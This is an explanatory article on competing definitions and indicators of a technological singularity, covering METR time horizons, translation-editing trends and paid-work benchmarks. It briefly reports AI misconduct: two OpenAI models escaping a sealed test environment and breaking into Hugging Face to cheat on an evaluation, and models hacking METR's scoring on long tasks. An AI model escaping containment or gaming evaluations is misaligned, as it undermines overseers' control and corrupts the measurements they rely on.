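# How near is a technological singularity? The competing indicators and why experts disagree about them

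## What is a technological singularity, and what would it mean to be near one?

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological progress, driven by machines that improve machines, becomes too fast for people to predict or steer. The idea dates to the 1950s, and for most of its history it was discussed by science fiction writers and a few mathematicians. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said that the singularity had arrived. Other technology leaders made similar claims, and many researchers replied that it had not arrived.

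Some of that disagreement is about AI, but a good deal of it is about what "singularity" means. Sanders (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that there is no agreed threshold that anyone could measure. Writers have used the word for at least four different events, any one of which could happen without the others.

### Four meanings

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely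 than not that the first ultraintelligent machine would appear in the twentieth century, but none did.

Good's machine is now usually called superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. The loop is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes better AI systems, which then do that research better. Good's definition is stricter than the argument needs, because the argument depends only on the machine's ability to design machines. A system that was brilliant at AI research but hopeless at law could start the loop. So an intelligence explosion requires recursive self-improvement and ends in superintelligence, but it could begin before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks.

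In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that once minds greater than human drive progress, "our models must be discarded". The singularity in this sense is a limit on prediction. Part of his evidence came from science fiction writers who tried to work out in detail what technology might do. They had once thought the future became unknowable only millions of years ahead, but now they kept finding that it did so soon. Vinge took the word from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had apparently used it for ordinary technological progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

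Vinge described AI as one of four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. Large computer networks might also "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers might become close enough to make the user superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He treated recursive self-improvement as a likely consequence of superhuman intelligence, not as part of the definition of a singularity. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast is still open.

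Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who popularized the term, thinks of the singularity as a period that people live through. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, ending in a merger of biological thinking with technology. He expected human-level AI around 2029 and the merger around 2045. The 2045 date rests largely on hardware. According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he projected that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s, extended the trend, and combined it with a guess at how much machine computation would cause a large disruption to society, so the date depends on that guess as well as on the trend.

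A singularity in Kurzweil's sense requires both machine intelligence far beyond the human level and a way of joining it to human brains. It does not require AI systems to run their own research, because Kurzweil attributes the acceleration to technology as a whole.

Economists such as William Nordhaus use "singularity" to mean a sharp rise in economic growth. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and one that grows by 30% a year doubles in under three. A singularity in this sense does not require AGI, superintelligence or recursive self-improvement. AI that was worse than people at many things could still cause one if it automated enough work, while a superintelligence that was never used outside the laboratory would not. In a December 2026 interview that Sanders reports, Altman said that AI would make society much richer but that GDP might still go down because AI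 makes things so much cheaper. If so, the singularity he expects would not show up as a jump in GDP growth.

### Exponential growth never gets there

The name comes from mathematics. A singularity there is a point where a function breaks down, usually because it has shot off towards infinity, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains. Ordinary exponential growth does not do this. Take a quantity x that starts at 1 and stands for, say, the capability of AI, and let it grow at a constant rate of 10% a year, compounded continuously:

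dx/dt = 0.1x

After ten years x has reached 2.7. It doubles every 6.9 years and goes on doubling every 6.9 years for ever.

Now suppose that better AI also does better AI research, so that the growth rate itself rises with x. The simplest version makes the growth rate proportional to x:

dx/dt = 0.1x²

The solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.1t), where t is the time in years. Growth starts at the same 10% a year, but the first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. These times add up to 10 years, so x doubles infinitely many times in the first ten years and becomes infinite at year 10.

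| Year | x at a constant growth rate (dx/dt = 0.1x) | x at a rising growth rate (dx/dt = 0.1x²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 8 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite |

No real quantity becomes infinite. Chips, energy or time for experiments would run short first, and the infinity only means that the equation has stopped describing the world. The date is also very sensitive to the exponent. Replacing x² with x^1.1, and changing nothing else, moves the date when x becomes infinite from year 10 to year 100. With an exponent of exactly 1, x never becomes infinite. Good's argument shows that a loop could exist, but it doesn't establish the exponent, which determines whether there is an explosion at all.

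Kurzweil's singularity is the milder kind. In *The Six Epochs*, the rate of progress doubles every decade. This is exponential growth, and Kurzweil says growth rates "will still be finite", though steep enough to look vertical. No date on such a curve is mathematically special. Kurzweil describes a "knee of the curve" after which growth turns explosive, but its position depends on how the graph is drawn, and stretching the vertical axis moves it to an earlier year. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth similarly points out that from anywhere on an exponential, the curve ahead looks impossibly steep and the curve behind looks flat. The impression of being at a critical point is therefore not evidence that we have reached one.

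### What an indicator can measure

People estimate how near a singularity is using indicators, which are things they can measure now and treat as evidence. An indicator can measure a level (what AI can do today), a rate (how much AI improves in a year) or a change in that rate.

Measuring the level alone cannot distinguish the two curves in the table, because both pass through x = 2. Nor can a single early measurement of the growth rate, because both start at 10% a year. Only one curve's growth rate rises, and this takes a while to see. After two years the curves stand at 1.22 and 1.25. If measurements were off by 5%, it would take nearly three of the ten available years for the gap to exceed the error, and few measures of AI are that exact.

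"Near" can also mean either close in time or close in level. On the rising curve, half the time has already gone when x = 2, and one year is left when x = 10, although x still has infinitely far to go. An observer who judged by the level would think the singularity was far away until very late.

Some indicators should change before a singularity and others after it. The share of AI research done by AI should rise before an intelligence explosion, because it is the supposed cause. Output and employment figures will probably change afterward, since firms need time to change how they work. But if an economist uses "singularity" to mean a break in economic growth, output figures measure the singularity directly.

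In 1993, Vinge proposed some signs that a singularity was approaching: machines would take over increasingly high-level work, and even radical ideas would spread ever faster and soon become commonplace. If no singularity was coming, he expected progress in computer hardware to begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. But he also thought the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it. If so, the signs might indicate the decade but not the exact date.

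### The dispute of 2026

Altman had been using the word "singularity" for a year before it caused an uproar. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon", the boundary of a black hole from which nothing returns, and that "the takeoff has started". Takeoff is the field's term for the moment when AI begins to improve itself (Fortune, 2025). Altman did not yet claim that this self-improvement was fully automated, and he described a gradual change, with people in the 2030s still playing games and swimming in lakes.

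In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference by saying that humanity was at the "foothills of the singularity". A few hours later, Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, asked him about the phrase. Hassabis replied that he interpreted the word to mean "the era that we're in". By that definition, his claim can hardly be false. As signs, he cited that AI agents had become useful, that coding had started to work properly and that parts of science and mathematics were speeding up. These observations were true, but they don't amount to a singularity in any of the four older senses. Hassabis did not say that they did, and in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) he put even AGI up to four years away. At an event that the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) wrote up in June, he said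 that people would recognise the foothills when they looked back in ten years.

Then, in July, two OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. In a podcast released a few days later, on 25 July, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took this to mean that AI could now improve itself, but the remarks Zahn quotes do not mention self-improvement. Altman said that he and his colleagues were now in the moment they used to talk about, not very seriously, over lunch, and he offered no test that anyone could check.

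*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent AI advances. According to Live Science, Musk's reasons were that AI systems had hacked outside computers and solved open mathematical problems. Both claims were true, but Musk did not say why these feats should mark a singularity, and neither implies that progress has escaped prediction or control.

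The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, complained that none of these executives had defined the term and went through the candidate definitions himself. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, found that AI met none of them:

- On jobs, employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI were hiring again, and the promised age of abundance had not come.
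- On control, people could still switch the systems off. A human at OpenAI had launched the Hugging Face test, without the company's ordinary safeguards.
- Humans had not merged with machines, and the future had not become impossible to foresee.
- On Good's definition, AI should beat the best experts at everything. Of ten expert-level tasks from an earlier bet, Marcus counted "no more than two" that AI could do.

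The tests in this list address different questions. Rehiring is evidence against a break in the economy, but it is little evidence against an intelligence explosion, which could begin inside one company while the rest of the economy kept hiring. The ten tasks, which include writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, test for AGI or something beyond it, and an AI would not need to write films to speed up AI research. Marcus counted before the AI-written mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, so the number may be out of date.

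Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), applied two tests that they attributed to Vinge, whether a system repeatedly improves itself and whether machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. They concluded that current AI fails both. On the first test, they argued that a model's internal parameters are fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face was identical afterwards and had learned nothing. This is correct, but Good's argument requires only that a machine design its successor, not that it alter itself while running. Riemer and Peter accepted that AI already generates training data and writes code for the systems around it, and they made the better point that people still start and direct each round of that work.

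On the second test, they held that there is "no single ladder" on which to compare human and machine intelligence, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If so, no machine could clearly pass or fail the test of "exceeds human intelligence". Good's wording avoids this problem because it requires a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, which plainly no machine did in 2026.

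Other critics used different tests for a singularity. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it would involve both a loss of control over AI and an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. The escape looked a little like a loss of control, although OpenAI was able to shut the models down, but the second condition "didn't happen at all". Seth required AI to be good at everything and change everything, which it had not done. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's view was closer to Altman's. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but noted that current systems cannot keep learning from experience. He added that people might enter a singularity without noticing, much as someone who falls into a large black hole feels nothing special at the event horizon.

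A shared definition would not have fully settled this dispute. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported on two South African experts who agreed on the test and still reached different verdicts. But the dispute here was mainly about the definition. The two sides hardly disagreed about what the models had done, and the singularity had more or less begun in Hassabis's sense but not in Good's.

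Altman's wording changed within months. On 6 December 2026, he said in an interview that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). AI had not become weaker since July, but Altman now described "full" recursive self-improvement as a step that AI companies had yet to take, and said they would need common limits on how fast and how far it should go. This is much nearer to Good's meaning, under which "on the eve" is at least a claim that evidence could confirm or refute.

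## How long a task can AI finish without help?

An AI that did its own research would have to work for long stretches with nobody to correct it. The best-known indicator of how close AI is to doing this is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. The length of a task is measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR, a nonprofit research group, introduced the measure in March 2025, and people now often cite its chart of time horizons when they argue about how fast AI is improving.

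The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not the time the AI spends on it, and they indicate how hard the task is. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR measures it

METR starts with a collection of tasks, 228 in the version it introduced in January 2026. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as looking up a fact, take a person a few minutes or less, and the hardest take eight hours or more. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result quickly. METR does not count a long list of small jobs as a long task. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up.

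METR then pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A typical task gets about four attempts, and its length is the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.) When too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's public data and found that 29% of the task lengths were expert estimates.

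Next, METR connects the AI to software that lets it use tools, and has it attempt each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious attempts by hand, because models sometimes trick the scoring program instead of doing the task.

The last step is to fit a curve. AI generally succeeds less often at tasks that take people longer, and METR describes this with a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% for very short tasks to near 0% for very long ones. Write p for the chance of success, t for the human time and H for the 50% horizon. The formula that Nguyen and Fithian give for METR's curve then amounts to:

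ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(H / t)

The slope b sets how steeply the probability of success falls each time the task doubles in length. METR picks the b and H that best match each model's successes and failures.

If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6, its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles. A one-hour task is four doublings shorter than 16 hours, so the log-odds are 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, which gives a 92% chance of success. A 64-hour task is two doublings longer, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the chance is 23%. An 80% chance corresponds to log-odds of ln 4, or about 1.39, which puts the 80% horizon 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings below 16 hours, at about 3.2 hours. The 99% horizon is only about five minutes.

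A single model can have a horizon of 16 hours, 3.2 hours or five minutes, depending on how often it has to succeed. METR publishes the 50% and 80% figures. It does not publish a 99% figure because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate.

A model can succeed consistently on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it first estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

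### From minutes to a working week

The March 2025 study used 170 tasks and covered models going back to 2019. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months, and the trend was smooth.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the oldest models. But it fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. The models had not changed, but the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It considers the new collection better,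 but the revision shows how much the apparent speed of progress depends on the choice of tasks.

The table gives some of METR's estimates based on its enlarged collection of tasks. METR calculates the intervals by repeating the estimate many times on random samples of its tasks and runs.

| Model | Year of release | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
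| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

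METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and presented results on a new collection with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's original headline figure was a doubling every seven months, but some news reports compared the new rate with a four-month doubling on the original chart, which would suggest that little had changed.

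If the trend continued from the Mythos Preview estimate of May 2026, AI would reach a month of work in spring 2027 or spring 2028, depending on how fast the horizon doubles. A full-time month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings above 16 hours. That takes about 12 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and 24 months if it doubles every seven. Starting from a 40-hour week in November 2026 gives similar dates, mid-2027 or early 2028.

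These dates are for 50% success. With the slope assumed above, the 80% horizon is always 2.3 doublings behind the 50% horizon, so a model that could do a month's work 80% of the time would come about 8 months later on the fast trend and 16 months later on the slow one.

### How far to trust the numbers

The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and estimated how long the rest would take. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that the tasks behind its original calculation had mostly taken people eight hours or less, so METR would have to build harder ones.

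Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, ran into this problem when checking her own forecast. In January 2026 she had guessed that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take that estimate literally, because the model had nearly exhausted the test. Locating the point where a model's success rate crosses 50% requires tasks that it fails, and Opus 4.6 failed so few that the interval extended to 66 hours.

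Cotra found the raw results more convincing than the estimate. METR had 19 software engineering tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra noted that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She concluded that the January forecast had been too cautious, because she no longer found it very plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

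Adding long tasks does narrow the uncertainty. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate with the old collection and 2.3 times with the larger one. But paying several professionals to spend a week each on the same task is expensive, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November collection are also estimates, so METR still doesn't know very precisely how long the long tasks are.

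ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's calculation to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. METR averages only successful human attempts, and accounting for people who gave up or got the task wrong raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

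A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it moves the predicted arrival of a month-long horizon by only about four months on the fast trend and eight on the slow one. An error that grew with task length would matter more. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. They would finish those tasks faster than the people given the easy tasks would have, so the hard tasks would look too short and METR would be understating the growth.

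Nguyen and Fithian questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted results excluded from the fitting data more accurately than METR's did.

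So part of the growth between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 was easier to achieve than it looks on the chart. But this can't explain the fast growth since then, which was all above the flat stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5.3 hours nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth is exponential.

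According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, the AI cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, for example by hacking the evaluation. METR rescores the runs it catches, but any it misses make the horizon look longer than it is.

### Is the trend bending upwards?

If the length of tasks AI can finish were growing faster than exponentially, its doubling time would shrink. METR looked for this in March 2025 by fitting a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. But both conclusions are based on models released up to March 2025, and most of the fast growth came later.

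The trend in version 1.1 looks more like a bend, because the doubling time is shorter when measured from later starting years: 196 days from 2019, 131 from 2023 and 89 from 2024. If it had kept shrinking, the November figure should have been below 89 days, but it was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks again, but the figures fit a single speed-up around 2024 better than a continuing acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a clear speed-up in several measures at about that time, but cautioned that it may be limited to verifiable tasks.

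Reinforcement learning, which AI companies began to use heavily in 2024, is a plausible cause of a step in the trend. In this method, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argued that reinforcement learning could drive fast progress only while it was a small part of the companies' computing budgets, when the computing used for it could still grow tenfold in a year. The essay predicted that the trend would slow in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling in 2027. The 3.6-month figure shows no slowdown so far.

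Readers of the essay also said that the 80% horizons of recent models seemed to be growing more slowly than the 50% horizons, although the two had previously moved together. One reader pointed out that some METR staff suspected noise in the latest 50% estimates. METR says the two trends are very similar. If the readers are right, the extrapolations above are too fast for any work that needs reliability.

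### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks are tidier than most work, with complete instructions, a clear test of success and no need to consult colleagues. The people METR times are also new to each task, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be quicker.

METR's original study scored its tasks for "messiness", the features that make real work harder than a test, and found that AI did worse on the messier ones. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argued that this should have been the main finding, because no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. That figure is badly out of date, since the models METR tested then had horizons of about an hour at most, but the gap between tidy and messy tasks may well remain. METR later found that AI scores substantially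 lower when its work is judged as a whole rather than only on whether it passes automatic tests.

Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate horizons for real work at 80% reliability of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

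Naam's ratios are less damaging to METR than they look. The longer horizons come from converting another score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, into METR's units, rather than from METR's own measurements. An employee's request may also depend on knowledge of the company that the AI doesn't have. Even so, ratios this large are hard to explain by a flaw in the conversion alone, and they concern the kind of work that AI would have to take over to run its own research.

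The headline figure can also be too low. METR's *Progress Report* describes AI completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress is easy to check. These projects included rebuilding an existing program, finding security flaws and making code run faster. The same systems were much weaker at work that needed strategic judgement. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so there is no single length of task that AI can finish.

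### The judgement tasks of November 2026

Research involves many decisions that no program can score, such as which question to work on next, so METR included some tasks that depend on judgement in its November update. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff, who do this work themselves, scored the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

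The models are also getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated the best designs of a year earlier "clearly below the bar", and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A design can clear the bar and still be of no use to anyone at METR, presumably because the bar is for competent work and METR would need something better before adopting it.

These results are hard to turn into a trend because there are only a few judgement tasks, and ratings such as "borderline" can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are by nature "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects this to continue. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models fell short.

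The results matter for an intelligence explosion because research needs both kinds of work. If AI can write and run an experiment that would take a person a week, but can't tell which experiments are worth running, people still have to choose. They might choose much faster than before because AI does so much of the other work, but research would still depend on their decisions.

### What horizon would be long enough?

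METR does not claim that any particular horizon means automation. It says an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, because its tests cover a narrow range of tasks, are tidier than real work and lack its context. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that the chart does not measure how many jobs AI could displace or how likely an AI takeover is, though people have used it to argue about both. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes METR's Sydney Von Arx as saying that "people are reading too much into the graph".

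The reliability a user needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone can catch it, as a reader commented on Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. A researcher who checks everything can use an AI that succeeds half the time and keep only the good results. A company that sends the output straight to customers might need 95% or 99.9% reliability. AI research is closer to the first case wherever checking is easy, so AI could speed it up at a horizon that would be useless in many other jobs.

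Forecasters who want a date still have to choose which horizon to use as the threshold, and they have little to guide them. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that a six-month horizon would probably be enough for AI companies to do research and development about twice as fast. In early November 2026, when public models had a horizon of about a week, METR reported that AI might already be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Anthropic's internal models may have had much longer horizons than the public ones, or the estimate of the speed-up may have been too high. If neither is true, a one-week horizon was enough, and the six-month guess was about 25 times too long.

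## How does AI compare with people on paid work and open scientific problems?

In 2022 a translation company announced that it had measured how fast AI was approaching the singularity, based on the time professional translators need to correct machine translations. Unlike METR's test tasks, the translations were real work that customers had paid for. Researchers have since built broader tests from paid work, and in 2026 AI also began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. The two kinds of evidence are hard to reconcile, because AI that solves such problems still fails at most ordinary freelance projects.

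### A singularity in translation

Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* defines "Time to Edit" as the time a professional spends checking and correcting a machine-translated passage, divided by the number of words in it. The company had recorded over two billion edits by 136,000 freelancers. According to The Next Web (2023), the average fell almost linearly from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds in January 2023.

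Translated extended the line to one second per word, roughly how long a professional takes to check a colleague's translation that needs no changes. A fall of 1.5 seconds in about eight years is 0.19 seconds a year, so the line reaches one second in 2028. But the same line reaches zero in 2033, which is impossible because reading takes time. The decline has to level off, and the data cannot show whether it will do so above or below one second.

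The company also chose which translations to count. It left out sentences that translators didn't change, since there was no editing to time. As machine translation improves, translators leave more sentences unchanged, so the average covers a shrinking share of the machine's work, the sentences that still need correction. The company also left out sentences that took more than ten seconds per word to edit, and it included only six languages, for which machine translation already worked well.

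In any case, a straight-line trend is an odd sign of a singularity. Translated suggested that each further step towards human quality takes exponentially more resources, and that exponential gains in computing power, data and algorithms had kept pace. If so, progress is steady only because these inputs keep growing, which is unlike Good's loop, in which better machines make the next improvement easier.

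The largest inference is from translation to general intelligence. MultiLingual's *Translated Measured the Speed to Singularity in AI Using Trends in MT* (2022) reports that the company Translated defines the singularity as the point at which AI equals human intelligence. Translated argued that many AI researchers think solving translation is the closest thing to AGI, because language requires an accurate model of the world.

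Translated's later figures count against this. In 2022 the company found about 50 errors per thousand words in raw machine translation, 10 after a top translator had revised it and 5 after a second revision. Translated's *The Power of Languages* gives an error rate of 2.4 per thousand words for Lara, a newer system. If the company counted errors in the same way, Lara makes fewer errors than were left after two professionals had revised the older system's output. Yet AI plainly does not match human intelligence in every area.

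Translated sells both human and machine translation, and when it announced the measure it also forecast that demand would grow tenfold for human translation and a hundredfold for machine translation. This commercial interest doesn't make its data wrong, but the company has not been quick to update them. If the linear trend had continued, Time to Edit would now be about 1.3 seconds. In March 2026, Okdiario's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* still presented the old figures as current. Translated's *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft* still describes a linear decline towards a "singularity", but according to GALA's *Translated Introduces Lara 3*, the company promotes its latest system on quality scores, speed and cost.

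### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 real freelance projects in fields including architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The Decoder reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts their total value at more than $140,000, or about $600 each. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

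The AI receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work alone. Human judges then compare its work with the paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

In the July 2026 tests described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each model had a desktop computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Claude Fable 5. A second AI played a demanding client and sent work back for revision until it accepted the result or the budget ran out.

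In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5 made a much better ring than earlier AI models had, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, and no client would have accepted the ring as finished. In another project, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was malformed.

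The scores from November 2026 are in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the earlier ones come from the Center for AI Safety.

| Model | When reported | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | before July 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% |
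| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, though some of the early growth came from better tools and the AI critic, not from the models. The index also grades each project as a pass or a fail. A ring with bad prongs scores the same as no ring, so a model can improve for months with little effect on its score and then pass many projects at once. This may partly explain the jump between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, when the automation rate more than doubled but the score on AA-Briefcase, an office-work test that gives partial credit, rose only from 61.5% to 66.1%. Extending the curve could therefore predict too little progress or too much, because the models' work on the remaining projects may be nearly good enough, or those projects may need skills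 that the models lack entirely.

Time horizons do not work as a measure of AI's ability to do paid work in general. METR's curve depends on longer tasks being harder for AI, which seems to hold for software but not for other kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety found that AI was no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. For example, current models cannot transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art or coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours.

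Even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could replace freelancers. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. A designer also has to find out what the client wants, and often has to revise the work when the client changes their mind.

### Office work and the missing human

AI looks better on OpenAI's GDPval, a test made up of tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the AI's answer with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, the best model equalled or beat the expert on just under half the tasks.

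A month later, the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests used real professional work and human judges, but GDPval mostly asks for documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many freelance projects require skilled use of design, video or audio software. The gap persists in newer tests. According to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 73.5% on multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting. It scores 21.3% on the Remote Labor Index. A claim that AI can do some percentage of paid work is therefore hard to interpret unless it lists the tasks tested.

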